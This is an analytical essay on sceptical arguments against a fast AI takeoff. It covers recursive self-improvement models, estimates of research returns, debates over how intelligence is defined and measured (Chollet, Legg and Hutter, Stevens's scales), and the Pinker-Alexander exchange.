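# Sceptical arguments against a fast AI takeoff: commercial incentives and the meaning of intelligence

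## What a fast takeoff is, and what its sceptics deny

In writing about artificial intelligence (AI), a takeoff is the period in which AI systems go from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. A fast takeoff lasts months or a few years, which leaves governments, firms and everyone else little time to adjust. It ends in superintelligence, meaning an AI system far more capable than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Most people who expect a fast takeoff do so because they think AI systems will take over the research that produces better AI systems, and the better systems will then do that research better still. This process is called recursive self-improvement. If each round of progress also comes faster than the last, it is called an intelligence explosion. Recursive self-improvement can happen without an intelligence explosion. For example, a company might hand all its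 research to AI and find that progress continues at much the old pace because the remaining problems have become harder.

In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) divides the fast-takeoff outlook into three claims: (1) AI will automate most of the work of building AI within a few years, dramatically speeding up that work; (2) superintelligence will quickly follow; and (3) superintelligence will transform the world very shortly after it arrives. Each claim combines a view about direction with a view about speed and scale. A sceptic can therefore accept the direction of all three claims and still reject a fast takeoff, as many do.

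### Good's argument and Bostrom's formula

The mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic argument in 1965, in a passage that Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) reproduces. (Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI.) Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Laid out step by step, with one step that he left implicit, the argument runs:

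1. Suppose that people build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So the machine is a better designer of machines than any person.
4. People designed this machine. A better designer could therefore produce a better one, which could produce a better one again.
5. So there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

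The third step follows from the definition, but the fourth is less secure. A machine that is better than any single engineer is not necessarily better than the several thousand engineers, with their computers, who built it. The usual modern reply is that one can run a great many copies of the machine. The main weakness, though, is the word "unquestionably", because "better" leaves open how much better, and how soon. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 10 per cent better than itself, that successor designs one 5 per cent better, the next manages 2.5 per cent, and so on. Every machine improves on its predecessor, yet none is ever more than about 21 per cent better than the first. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point against Good with formal models, in which an explosion need not follow if ideas become harder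 to find or if the loop runs short of an essential input.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom put the missing quantities into a ratio in his book *Superintelligence* (2014):

rate of improvement in intelligence = effort applied ÷ difficulty of improvement

He calls the effort "optimization power" and the difficulty "recalcitrance". While people do the research, the effort depends on their numbers, skill and tools. Once AI does most of it, the effort grows with the AI's intelligence, and the speed of progress depends on how the difficulty changes. If the difficulty stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially, with every doubling taking as long as the one before. That could still be a fast takeoff if the doublings are short. If the difficulty falls, each doubling takes less time than the last, and there is an explosion. If the difficulty rises in proportion to intelligence, the two cancel and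 intelligence grows only linearly. If it rises faster than that, progress slows down even though machines do all the work.

Bostrom thought the difficulty might well be low around the human level, for instance because a system that had just learned to read with understanding could at once absorb whole libraries. This is a conjecture about the denominator, whose value the formula does not specify. The formula also assumes that intelligence can have a rate of increase.

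### How fast is fast

Writers disagree about how quick a takeoff must be to count as "fast". Bostrom reserved the word for a takeoff lasting minutes, hours or days, and called one lasting months or years "moderate". In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), the technologist Ramez Naam, a sceptic, describes the fast takeoff as a surge to superintelligence in "a year, months, or even days".

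In 2018, Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the attempt to make AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend), proposed a test based on world output, the value of everything the world produces in a year, rather than on a measure of intelligence. Takeoff is slow if output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, and fast if the one-year doubling comes first.

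Christiano's slow takeoff is extremely quick by any historical standard. World output has recently grown by about 3 per cent a year, a rate at which it doubles in some 23 years. To double in four years, it would have to grow by about 19 per cent a year, nearly twice China's rate in its best decades. Christiano even held that a slower takeoff means faster progress. He meant that the dispute is about the years before superintelligence. On the slow view, competing firms will already have built and sold AI that is remaking the economy while still well short of superintelligence, whereas on the fast view the weaker systems matter little until the strong one appears.

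Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of a sudden takeoff, criticised the test in a 2021 written exchange with Christiano. He expected growth to stay near 5 per cent a year until a powerful AI ended the world as we know it, because regulation and slow institutions would keep weaker systems from affecting the economy much. He argued, for example, that designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day does little good when approval and bureaucracy cause almost all of the delay. This seems right as a criticism of the test, since an AI company could in principle go from human-level systems to far more capable ones within a year while measured economic output barely changed.

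So the labels mislead in both directions. A person may expect a slow takeoff in Christiano's sense and still think that society has only a few years to adjust, as Christiano himself does. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that by November 2026 Christiano expected very rapid progress very soon and wanted a pause.

### How companies build AI systems and others measure them

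The modern case depends on a few technical concepts. Compute is the computing power that companies use to train, test or run AI systems. A training run is the one-off, compute-heavy process that produces a model. Computers gradually adjust a vast number of the model's internal values until its outputs improve. For a leading model this takes around three months, and nobody can use or sell the model until the run is finished. The company then needs more compute to run the model for customers or for its own research. It also needs compute to test new ideas on a small scale before using them in a large run.

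Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at several billion dollars. It says that only five companies have been able to spend that much, and that three of them have had little success. It also says that the world's AI computing capacity has grown by a factor of 1,000 since the start of 2022. Part of that growth came from switching existing chip factories to AI chips, which can continue only until there are none left to switch.

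Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a rule for scoring the answers. A single benchmark soon stops being useful because strong models approach full marks. The research organisation Epoch AI therefore publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score per model estimated from many benchmarks. Epoch AI estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model together, so readers can compare old and new models even if nobody has run them on the same tests.

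METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports a time horizon instead. Its researchers record how long skilled people take to do a range of tasks, mostly in software. They then have a model attempt the same tasks and find the length of task at which it succeeds half the time (or, in a stricter version, 80 per cent of the time). A horizon of two hours means that the model has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours, not that the model itself works for two hours. According to Williams, the 50 per cent horizon has doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and closer to every three or four months since 2024.

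Both measures are limited to tasks whose answers a machine can mark right or wrong. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam objects that this favours clear-cut tasks over messier real work. A steep line on either chart is good evidence of rapid progress on the kind of task tested, but much of the dispute is about how far that progress carries over to the work of a research laboratory.

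### Software, chips and factories

Good discussed only machines that design machines. Forethought distinguishes three loops through which AI could improve AI, and they differ greatly in speed.

In the software loop, AI improves the algorithms, the training data and the methods for getting more out of a finished model. Each cycle takes months, mainly because the next model has to be trained. In the chip technology loop, AI does the design work of leading chip companies such as NVIDIA and TSMC. Fitting the new technology into factories and then producing a stock of new chips adds many months. In the chip production loop, AI and robots mine the raw materials and build and run the factories, and a new factory takes years to build.

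Forethought expects companies to automate software first, then chip design, then chip production, with each feedback loop still running when the next one starts. An intelligence explosion might therefore need software alone, software and chip design, or all three. Software alone would be the most sudden route and the least certain. Forethought gives it about a 50 per cent chance of accelerating once AI does all the research, against 75 per cent for software with chip design and 90 per cent for all three. It calls these numbers very rough and sets aside regulation, conflict and other human obstacles.

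They also estimate how far each loop could go before reaching physical limits. Better software might multiply the effective power of a given stock of chips by about a trillion, equal to about four jumps the size of the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, two of OpenAI's earlier language models. Better chips might multiply it by another million, and more factories by another 100,000 using only Earth's energy. The software figure is very uncertain because it depends on a guess about how much more efficient than a human brain a learning system could be.

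The division matters to the sceptic because an intelligence explosion need not be a fast takeoff. In one scenario that Forethought finds fairly plausible, software and chip design are too weak to accelerate by themselves, and the full chain starts at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 and then accelerates. A successful objection to the software loop therefore rules out a takeoff lasting months, but not the slower routes.

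### The case as its holders put it in late 2026

The current argument replaces Good's single machine with a workforce. Situational Awareness' 2024 essay *From AGI to Superintelligence* imagined the AI equivalent of perhaps 100 million people working on algorithms day and night, compared with a few hundred researchers at a leading laboratory. Tom Davidson of Forethought estimated in 2025 that the top human researchers behind the biggest innovations might number only in the double digits. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* (2025), which reports his estimate, compares the change to a city the size of New York taking over all AI research from a single family.

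The most authoritative account of a fast takeoff is *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026). Its twenty-two authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, the two leading AI companies. The paper defines an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. As AI systems become better and faster at research, they enlarge the effective research workforce, which then produces better AI systems, and the cycle repeats. The paper calculates that once AI reaches expert level at today's running costs, one leading company's compute could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, whereas such companies now employ thousands.

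Whether the loop speeds up depends on whether a quantity called r, the returns to research, is greater than 1. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. It plays the same role as Bostrom's ratio, but in a form that researchers can try to measure. Suppose r is 1.5 and AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When cumulative research effort has doubled, software is about 2.8 times as efficient, so the same chips run 2.8 times as many researchers. The next doubling requires twice as much work as the last, but with 2.8 times the workforce it takes only about 71 per cent as long. The doubling after that is shorter again by the same proportion. If r is 0.7 instead, each doubling takes 23 per cent longer than the one before, and the explosion fizzles out.

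Chan and colleagues take central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's study of three subfields of AI research. If r stayed at such levels and nothing else got in the way, which are both large conditions, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. Forethought cites an estimate of 1.2 with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, which includes values above and below the threshold.

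Chan and colleagues also acknowledge obstacles. Research gets harder as people use up the easy discoveries, experiments need compute, training needs data, some tasks may resist automation, and long training runs are hard to shorten. They find mixed evidence on compute and no direct evidence on time-consuming processes. They also say that the productivity gains from automation are not yet large enough to set off an explosion, although newer systems are probably approaching that level. They conclude that the path is coherent and consistent with what we know, and that the stakes justify preparing for it now.

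Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a widely followed podcast, goes further. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away. By November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he thought AI as good as the best humans at AI research was at most a couple of years away, and possibly a couple of months. He expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly in 2027.

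Progress in mathematics changed Patel's mind. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 one reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in 2026 one solved a million-dollar Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel grants the philosopher Toby Ord's objection that these systems prove things without asking deep questions or opening new fields, but he replies that AI research hardly needs them to. Mathematicians value a conjecture mostly for the concepts that come out of trying to settle it, whereas an AI company mainly wants to know whether a new recipe trains a model more cheaply or makes it smarter, and it can find out by trying. Persistence and a wide knowledge of neighbouring fields ought therefore to be more useful in AI research than in mathematics.

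His example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models. It appeared in 2017, but a researcher friend of his believes that people could have invented it two years earlier from ideas already in circulation. The example is suggestive, but it looks stronger in hindsight, because an automated researcher in 2015 would have had to find the useful combination of ideas among all the others without knowing which one would work.

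Patel's position is also compatible with a low opinion of present systems. In a follow-up, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, he says that AI is still worse than humans at almost everything, and that GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but cannot edit his videos. He claims that narrow skill at AI research would be enough to produce, in one year, an advance as large as that from GPT-3 to GPT-6, and that general ability would follow from that advance.

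Others have changed their views too. Jack Clark (2026) wrote in *Automating AI Research* in May that he now reluctantly believes AI research will be automated from end to end. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, changed its dates in November, chiefly because METR had estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now think it likely that in 2027 a company will do better with AI researchers alone than with the best human team and no AI. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Less than three months earlier, the group's most bullish member had given even odds that the first of these milestones would be reached by the end of 2028.

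### What the sceptics deny

Most sceptics with serious arguments accept that AI is improving quickly. Naam expects incredibly rapid progress compared with nearly any other technology. He denies only that the self-improvement loop can sustain itself, since he calculates that it would have to be five to ten times stronger. Cunningham and colleagues also find that the loop is too weak at present, but that it is getting stronger. Williams, who leans to the sceptical side, counts the psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan among those he calls responsible sceptics, and he admits that none of the arguments he knows of is conclusive. Sceptics have reason to be cautious, because even forecasters with proven records have underestimated AI. In a 2022 tournament, a group of them gave it a 2.3 per cent chance of a gold-medal score at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

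The sceptics disagree with Patel or with Chan and colleagues about speed and scale, on four independent points. Someone who thinks the loop could sustain itself may still doubt that investors will pay for it, and even Chan and colleagues accept that superhuman AI might not speed up technology very much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time.

| What sceptics deny | What a fast takeoff needs | Why they doubt it |
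|---|---|---|
| That the claim is well defined | A single quantity, "intelligence", that can go on rising far past the human level | The word covers many different abilities, and extra ability may achieve less and less |
| That the loop sustains itself | AI that speeds up research by more than research gets harder | Good ideas become scarcer, and testing them takes compute |
| That anyone can pay for it | Investors who fund ever larger training runs before the returns come in | A model may lose its lead before it has earned back its cost |
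| That it would quickly change the world | Firms, factories and regulators that move nearly as fast as the AI | Adoption, construction and physical trials take years |

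## Whether "intelligence" is precise enough to extrapolate

Good's argument and Bostrom's formula both treat intelligence as something a machine can have more and more of. Many sceptics object that the word has at least three meanings and that the argument slides between them. Intelligence can mean a score on a test. It can mean skill at solving problems, including problems that nobody has put in a test. It can also mean power over the world, as when people say that intelligence put humans rather than chimpanzees in charge of the planet. The slide goes like this:

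1. An AI system's test scores rise as its makers spend more on compute.
2. So its intelligence is rising, and nothing obvious will stop it.
3. Intelligence is what gave humans their power over the world.
4. So continued spending will produce a machine with almost unlimited power.

The second step infers a skill from a test score, and the third infers power from that skill. Each inference is a factual claim that needs its own evidence, which is easy to overlook when "intelligence" is used for all three. Either inference might be sound, since a system that does well on programming tests may well be good at programming.

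*Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, an essay in the online newsletter Notes from the Circus, cites the psychologist Edwin Boring, who wrote in 1923 that "intelligence is what the tests test". Boring offered this as a narrow starting point for rigorous discussion. The essay objects that people have since assumed, without showing it, that whatever lies behind the scores comes in amounts. One of its examples is Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who wrote that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, and that the economic value of linearly increasing intelligence is "super-exponential". Together, these statements imply that each doubling of resources multiplies economic value by a larger factor than the doubling before. One could check that claim against accounts and sales figures without using the word "intelligence".

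### Chollet's case against the brain in a jar

François Chollet, the engineer who created the deep-learning library Keras, published the best-known conceptual attack in 2017, in an essay called *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*. His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. The story of an explosion places intelligence inside an individual brain or program, which can supposedly become smarter whatever its situation.
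2. But no problem-solver is good at everything. According to the "no free lunch" theorem, no algorithm beats random guessing when one averages over all possible problems. Intelligence therefore exists only in relation to particular problems. An octopus specialises in being an octopus, and a human in being human.
3. A brain also needs a body and surroundings that suit it. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days, and children who grow up in the wild never properly acquire language.
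4. Most human ability lies outside the brain, in language, books, tools and institutions. A gifted person 10,000 years ago, with no writing and a language of fewer than 5,000 words, could do little with the gift.
5. So improving the brain alone achieves little, just as a factory does not produce more because somebody speeds up the conveyor belt. If brains were what mattered most, people with exceptional IQs would have exceptional power, and they do not.
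6. Civilisation as a whole designs AI, and civilisation has been improving itself for thousands of years at a roughly steady pace. Smarter machines will join that process without changing its character.

In a later podcast clip, *Many People are Einstein but in the Patent Clerk Days*, Chollet summed up his complaint by saying that the idea of an intelligence explosion relies on an implicit definition of intelligence.

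Yudkowsky, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered the essay passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). His reply to the second step uses a coin that may be biased. A simple predictor always gives heads a 73 per cent chance. A more general one follows Laplace's rule of succession, which puts the probability of heads at (M + 1) ÷ (M + N + 2) after M heads and N tails. After four heads and no tails, it gives heads five chances in six. This rule soon does about as well as the first predictor on a 73 per cent coin, and it also works on a 7 per cent coin. A person is more general still, and can notice that a sequence repeats heads, tails, tails. The most general of these predictors is Solomonoff induction, a mathematical ideal that no real computer can run. It covers every pattern that a program could generate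 and gives more weight to those with shorter programs.

The no-free-lunch theorem gives all possible sequences equal weight, and almost all of them have no pattern. If all sequences were equally likely, a thousand heads in a row would not help you predict the next toss. Our world has regularities, so some predictors are more general than others. A commenter in a forum thread on the essay *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion* noted that a superintelligent machine would only have to outperform humans in this universe.

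This answers the objection based on the theorem. However, Yudkowsky only ranks the predictors. He shows that a person is a more general predictor than Laplace's rule, but nothing in his example defines what it would mean for the person to be ten times or a million times more general.

His main reply to the third, fourth and fifth steps is that they would also show that humans cannot be much more capable than chimpanzees. Chimpanzees have bodies and surroundings too, and nobody could have inferred from the limits of the cleverest chimpanzee whether a human could reach the Moon. We can likewise infer little about machines from the limits of the cleverest human, since all human brains are nearly the same size and share the same basic design. This is a good reply to the argument from IQ, because Chollet observed a narrow range of brains and drew a conclusion about a much wider one.

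Yudkowsky's favourite counterexample is less persuasive. AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google DeepMind, taught itself the board game Go in three days, without human books or teachers, and surpassed what human players had learned over centuries. But it could play millions of games against itself, with perfectly known rules and an immediate result at the end of each one. Scientists usually have neither fully known rules nor immediate results. The example proves that a machine can do without human culture in at least one field, but not how many other fields are like Go.

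The computer scientist Boaz Barak took a position between the two. He agreed with Chollet that IQ is a poor guide to influence, and expected that some program would soon score 300, or whatever the maximum is. An IQ of 300 would not mean very much, because an IQ score measures how rare a result is among people. The scale has an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, and on the usual bell curve only about one person in 10⁴⁰ would reach 300, so no group of people could be large enough to calibrate the test at that level.

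Barak disagreed with Chollet about the sixth step. He argued that science has been accelerating because scientists use its results to make further progress. He also argued that discovery would speed up if we could simulate a population of average humans in greater numbers and at a higher speed. This second argument avoids the difficulty of extrapolating intelligence, because it requires no superhuman intelligence, only more and faster researchers, and we can measure both their number and their speed.

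### Two definitions, and what they let one predict

Perhaps a better definition would rescue the argument. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, two AI researchers, collected some 70 definitions and in 2007 distilled them into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then turned the sentence into a formula, which they called universal intelligence:

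Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, meaning anything a computer could simulate that responds to the agent's actions and gives it rewards. V is the total reward the agent can expect there, on a scale from 0 to 1. K is the complexity of the environment, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. The sum runs over all such environments and gives simpler ones more weight.

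In an example with two environments, the first has a program of 1 bit and so a weight of 1/2, and the second has a program of 3 bits and a weight of 1/8. Agent A earns 0.9 in the first and 0.1 in the second, so its score is 0.45 + 0.0125, or about 0.46. Agent B earns 0.5 and 0.9 and scores about 0.36, so A counts as more intelligent. But the length of a program depends on the programming language. In a language that swapped the two lengths, B would score higher, by about 0.51 to 0.16. Jan Leike and Hutter himself showed in 2015 that this problem also arises beyond toy cases, and concluded that the measure is entirely subjective in this respect.

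Under the most famous formal definition of machine intelligence, unlimited growth is impossible. The weights add up to no more than 1, so no agent can score above 1. An agent that scores 0.5 can become at most twice as intelligent, however long it goes on improving itself.

The upper limit on Legg and Hutter's intelligence score should not reassure anyone. The highest possible score belongs to an ideal agent that would outperform every human across the whole range of environments the score covers. In the MIRI reply, Yudkowsky calls the error of taking comfort from such a limit "bounded, therefore harmless", and points out that a supernova is not infinitely hot either. The limit results from how Legg and Hutter defined the score, so we cannot infer from it how much an agent near the limit could do, or how quickly a machine could get there.

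Chollet proposed his own definition in 2019, in *On the Measure of Intelligence*. Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, examines it in the form of a dialogue with a former student. Chollet defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", which he measures "with respect to priors, experience, and generalization difficulty". Priors are what the system knows before it starts. In simplified form, the definition is:

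intelligence = average over tasks of (skill reached × generalization difficulty) ÷ (priors + experience)

If two programs play chess equally well, but one needed a hundred games to learn and the other a hundred million, the first is far more intelligent. Generalization difficulty is the share of the final solution that the system could not carry over from its training. Chollet defines it as the length of the shortest program that solves the task when it can use the best solution from training, divided by the length of the shortest program that solves the task without it.

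Gurevich shows that this fraction also depends on the programming language. If the numerator is 1 bit and the denominator 100 bits, the difficulty is 1/100 and the task is nearly trivial for a trained system. In a language where every program is a million bits longer, the fraction becomes 1,000,001/1,000,100, which is almost 1, so the same task is about as difficult as a task can be. One can choose a sensible language and stick to it, but no computer program can calculate these shortest lengths in general, or even approximate them to within a fixed error. When Gurevich asked Leslie Valiant, a Turing Award winner, for his opinion, Valiant wanted to know what real-world phenomenon Chollet's model corresponds to.

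The definition has a bigger problem as a guide to takeoff, because it deliberately sets aside mere skill, and the self-improvement loop depends on skill at AI research. Chollet would call a system unintelligent if it needed a thousand times as much training as a human student to become a good AI researcher. Yet once its makers had paid for the training, they could run a million copies, and the loop would work just as well. The definition does give a reason not to infer general learning ability from a steep rise in test scores, since the extra skill may come from extra data, but it gives little reason to doubt that automated research could accelerate.

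### Thermometers, and machines a thousand times smarter

In 1946, the psychologist S. S. Stevens explained why some kinds of measurement allow more arithmetic than others. His classification shows exactly where talk of "more intelligence" goes wrong.

| Type of scale | What it tells you | Familiar example | What one could then say about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Which of two things has more | Places in a race | "This system is smarter than that one" |
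| Interval | Also whether two steps are equally large | Degrees Celsius | "Intelligence rose more this year than last" |
| Ratio | Also how many times more, because there is a true zero | Length, weight, kelvins | "This system is a thousand times smarter" |

"A thousand times smarter than a human" is meaningful only if somebody can say what zero intelligence is and what counts as equal amounts of it above zero. Temperature ratios also depend on where zero is. A day at 20°C is not twice as hot as one at 10°C, because 0°C is just the point at which water freezes. In kelvins, which start from absolute zero, the warmer day is only about 3.5 per cent hotter. Bostrom's formula, in which constant difficulty yields exponential growth, has the same problem, because intelligence can grow exponentially only if a doubling of intelligence means something.

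If we have only an ordinal scale, we can replace the scores with any others that keep the systems in the same order. Suppose a score s starts at zero and rises by one point a year. We could equally report exp(s), which is about 2.718 to the power s, or 1 ÷ (10 − s) while s is below 10.

| Year | s | exp(s) | 1 ÷ (10 − s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 5 | 148 | 0.2 |
| 8 | 8 | 2,981 | 0.5 |
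| 9 | 9 | 8,103 | 1 |
| 9.9 | 9.9 | 19,930 | 10 |
| 10 | 10 | 22,026 | infinite |

All three columns describe the same systems. The first shows steady progress, the second exponential growth, and the third an explosion that reaches infinity at the end of year ten. Nothing remarkable happens to the system in year ten, and the infinity appears only because the third measure divides by zero.

Ordinary test results can also show progress either slowing or growing steadily, depending on the measure. If a model answers 90 per cent of questions correctly one year, 99 per cent the next and 99.9 per cent the year after, its annual gain shrinks from 9 points to 0.9. But the average number of questions per mistake grows tenfold each year, from 10 to 100 to 1,000. Progress has nearly stopped if you want a good mark, but the second measure is much closer to what matters if you want to leave the system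 to work alone for a week.

The two most widely cited measures of AI progress differ in this way. The leading score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen in a roughly straight line in recent years, while METR's time horizon has kept doubling. Epoch AI assumes that a model's result on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's ability and the benchmark's difficulty. It sets the units by convention, placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The index is therefore an interval scale at best, like Celsius, and the scores do not mean that GPT-5 is 15 per cent more intelligent than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Under Epoch AI's assumptions, equal steps on the index multiply a model's odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor, so the straight line becomes an exponential curve if one plots the odds instead.

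Time horizons are measured in hours, which have a true zero, so a four-hour horizon is twice as long as a two-hour one. That makes them a ratio scale for the length of tasks, though not necessarily for ability. Going from one minute to two may require a much smaller improvement than going from one month to two, or a larger one. If the index gained 15 points a year while the horizon doubled every four months, each doubling would correspond to 5 points. A sceptic who cites the index's steady gain and an enthusiast who cites the horizon's doublings could therefore be describing the same history. An infinite horizon would mean only that the model's success rate stayed above one half however long the task, which might be true of a patient and careful system that was not exceptionally intelligent.

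Some facts about speed stay the same when the scale changes. If the pace of progress suddenly doubles from one month to the next, it will double at that moment on any smooth rescaling of the score, because the rescaling stretches the graph by the same factor just before the change as just after it. The time between two systems does not depend on the scale either. If human researchers would have taken five years to get from one model to another, and AI researchers take six months, the work went ten times as fast whatever the two models score. A sharp bend in a trend is therefore better evidence of a takeoff than a curve that merely looks steep.

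### Pinker, Alexander and the cruise ship

*An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (Pinker, 2026) sets out Steven Pinker's reasons for doubting AI doom scenarios, after he declined the blogger's challenge to a public debate. His first reason is that these scenarios treat intelligence as a quantity of power that can be extrapolated from animals to dull humans, to smart humans, to AI, and finally to a superintelligence with "perfect omniscience". Pinker regards an intelligent system as a mechanism that is good at some problems and not at others. He adds that its knowledge of the world is limited because it can get that knowledge only by observation and experiment.

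Alexander replied that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, that GPT-9 will likewise be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point the series will pass human beings. He granted that progress will presumably level off one day, but said nobody has a good argument that this will happen just before AI reaches the human level. He also reminded Pinker that in 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had noticed that language models could not work out how many trophies are on a table if someone puts down two and then adds another. Alexander had expected larger models to overcome such failures and Pinker had not. GPT-4 answered the question correctly.

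Alexander is right about Pinker's record. Pinker admits that he underestimated how capable language models would become, according to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese news report on his letter. But one of the remarks that Alexander holds against him was neither right nor wrong. In 2023 Pinker wrote that he doubted AI's common sense would "improve exponentially", when nobody had specified a scale for measuring it. This is the same mistake he accuses his opponents of making.

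Alexander uses statistics to argue that there is something general to measure. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the common factor g. He cites studies that find something similar in rats and primates. Among AI models, he reports, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto found that a single factor explains about 80 per cent of the variation in benchmark scores. This is a serious argument against the view that a machine's abilities are unrelated. Yet a common factor has no natural zero or unit. It can justify a ranking of models and, with some further assumptions, an interval scale, but it cannot establish that one model is a thousand times smarter than another or how much a given increase would allow a model to achieve.

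Alexander also cites a parody by Ben Garfinkel and colleagues, *On the Impossibility of Super-Sized Machines* (2017), which purports to prove that no machine can ever be larger than a human. Size is not one quantity. A snake is long but thin, and a short, fat person is neither clearly bigger nor clearly smaller than a tall, thin one. But a cruise ship is clearly bigger than a person. Alexander thinks that "intelligent", like most words, is vague in borderline cases but perfectly usable in extreme ones.

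This is a convincing answer to anyone who denies that a machine could be smarter than a human. A ship exceeds a person in length, width, height and weight, so it doesn't matter which of them we mean by "size". A superintelligence would be smarter than people in the same way, and we need only a ranking on each task to say so.

But the cruise ship comparison is a poor guide to how fast something grows. If shipbuilders double a ship's length each decade and keep its proportions, its volume grows eightfold each decade. If they add the same number of metres each decade, its length grows linearly and its volume grows by increasing amounts. We can account for these differences because length and volume have units and a known relation to each other, but we have neither for intelligence. The comparison therefore supports the claim that machines will surpass us, which is all Alexander uses it for,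 but doesn't tell us how fast a takeoff would be. It also doesn't address Pinker's point about observation and experiment, which concerns how quickly anything, however clever, can learn about the world.

Pinker (2026) returned to the subject at much greater length in November, in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire in Rand's voice, Robbins (2026) gives Pinker a point for calling intelligence a mechanism and not an elixir, and asks Alexander, "Smarter at what?" For a takeoff, the answer is AI research.

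### Must anyone know how to build it?

The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi, of the Institute for Future Studies in Stockholm, argues that the claim that recursive self-improvement is likely to happen by 2030 is baseless and gives us no reason for concern. Häggström (2026), in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*, quotes her at length from a video. She says that recursive self-improvement requires machines that can build something smarter than we are, but nobody can say exactly what operations a machine would have to carry out to do so, because we do not know how to build such a thing ourselves. If we did, she argues, we would already have done it.

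Olle Häggström, a mathematician at the same institute, objects that this reasoning would have us ignore every future technology, because nobody knows exactly how to build something that does not yet exist. On 11 September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine", and the next day Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Szilard and Einstein wrote to warn President Roosevelt about nuclear weapons in 1939, before anyone had built one. Häggström argues that their letter would have had no rational basis if Hattiangadi's reasoning were sound.

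Häggström is right about the general principle, and there is also a reply specific to AI. Engineers specified only a training procedure, which found the operations that today's models use to translate a sentence or prove a theorem. A company, or an AI that had taken over its research, could produce a smarter system in the same way without being able to answer Hattiangadi's question.

Even so, the nuclear example shows that a forecast needs a mechanism and a quantity to measure, as well as a possibility. Szilard's chain reaction would work only if each splitting atom released, on average, enough neutrons to split more than one other atom. In 1939 physicists measured how many neutrons uranium released and found the number high enough to take the idea seriously. They still did not know how to build a bomb, but they had a mechanism and a number that could have turned out too low. A prediction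 of superintelligence by 2030 that rests only on the idea that smart machines will make smarter ones is like Szilard's idea in 1933, before anyone had made that measurement.

### Chalmers's substitution

The philosopher David Chalmers addressed much of this in *The Singularity* (2010). He first set out the argument in terms of intelligence. AI+ is a machine more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ is a machine as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. If we can build AI+, it can build something better, and so on until we have AI++. The sequence depends on an assumption Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

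The comparison with the mouse already requires an interval scale, and the thesis about proportions a ratio scale. Chalmers was aware that many people doubt whether general intelligence exists, let alone whether one can measure it. So he showed that the argument can do without the word. In simplified form, the new version is:

1. There is some capacity, G, such that a system with more of G is proportionately better at creating systems with still more of G.
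2. We can create a system that has more of G than we have.
3. Some other capacity that we care about, H, rises along with G.
4. So, unless something gets in the way, G will explode, and H with it.

G could be skill at AI research rather than intelligence, and H could be skill at medicine, strategy or persuasion. Similarly, Yudkowsky wrote in the MIRI reply to Chollet that humans have nuclear weapons and octopuses do not, and that anyone who dislikes calling this a gap in intelligence may call it something else.

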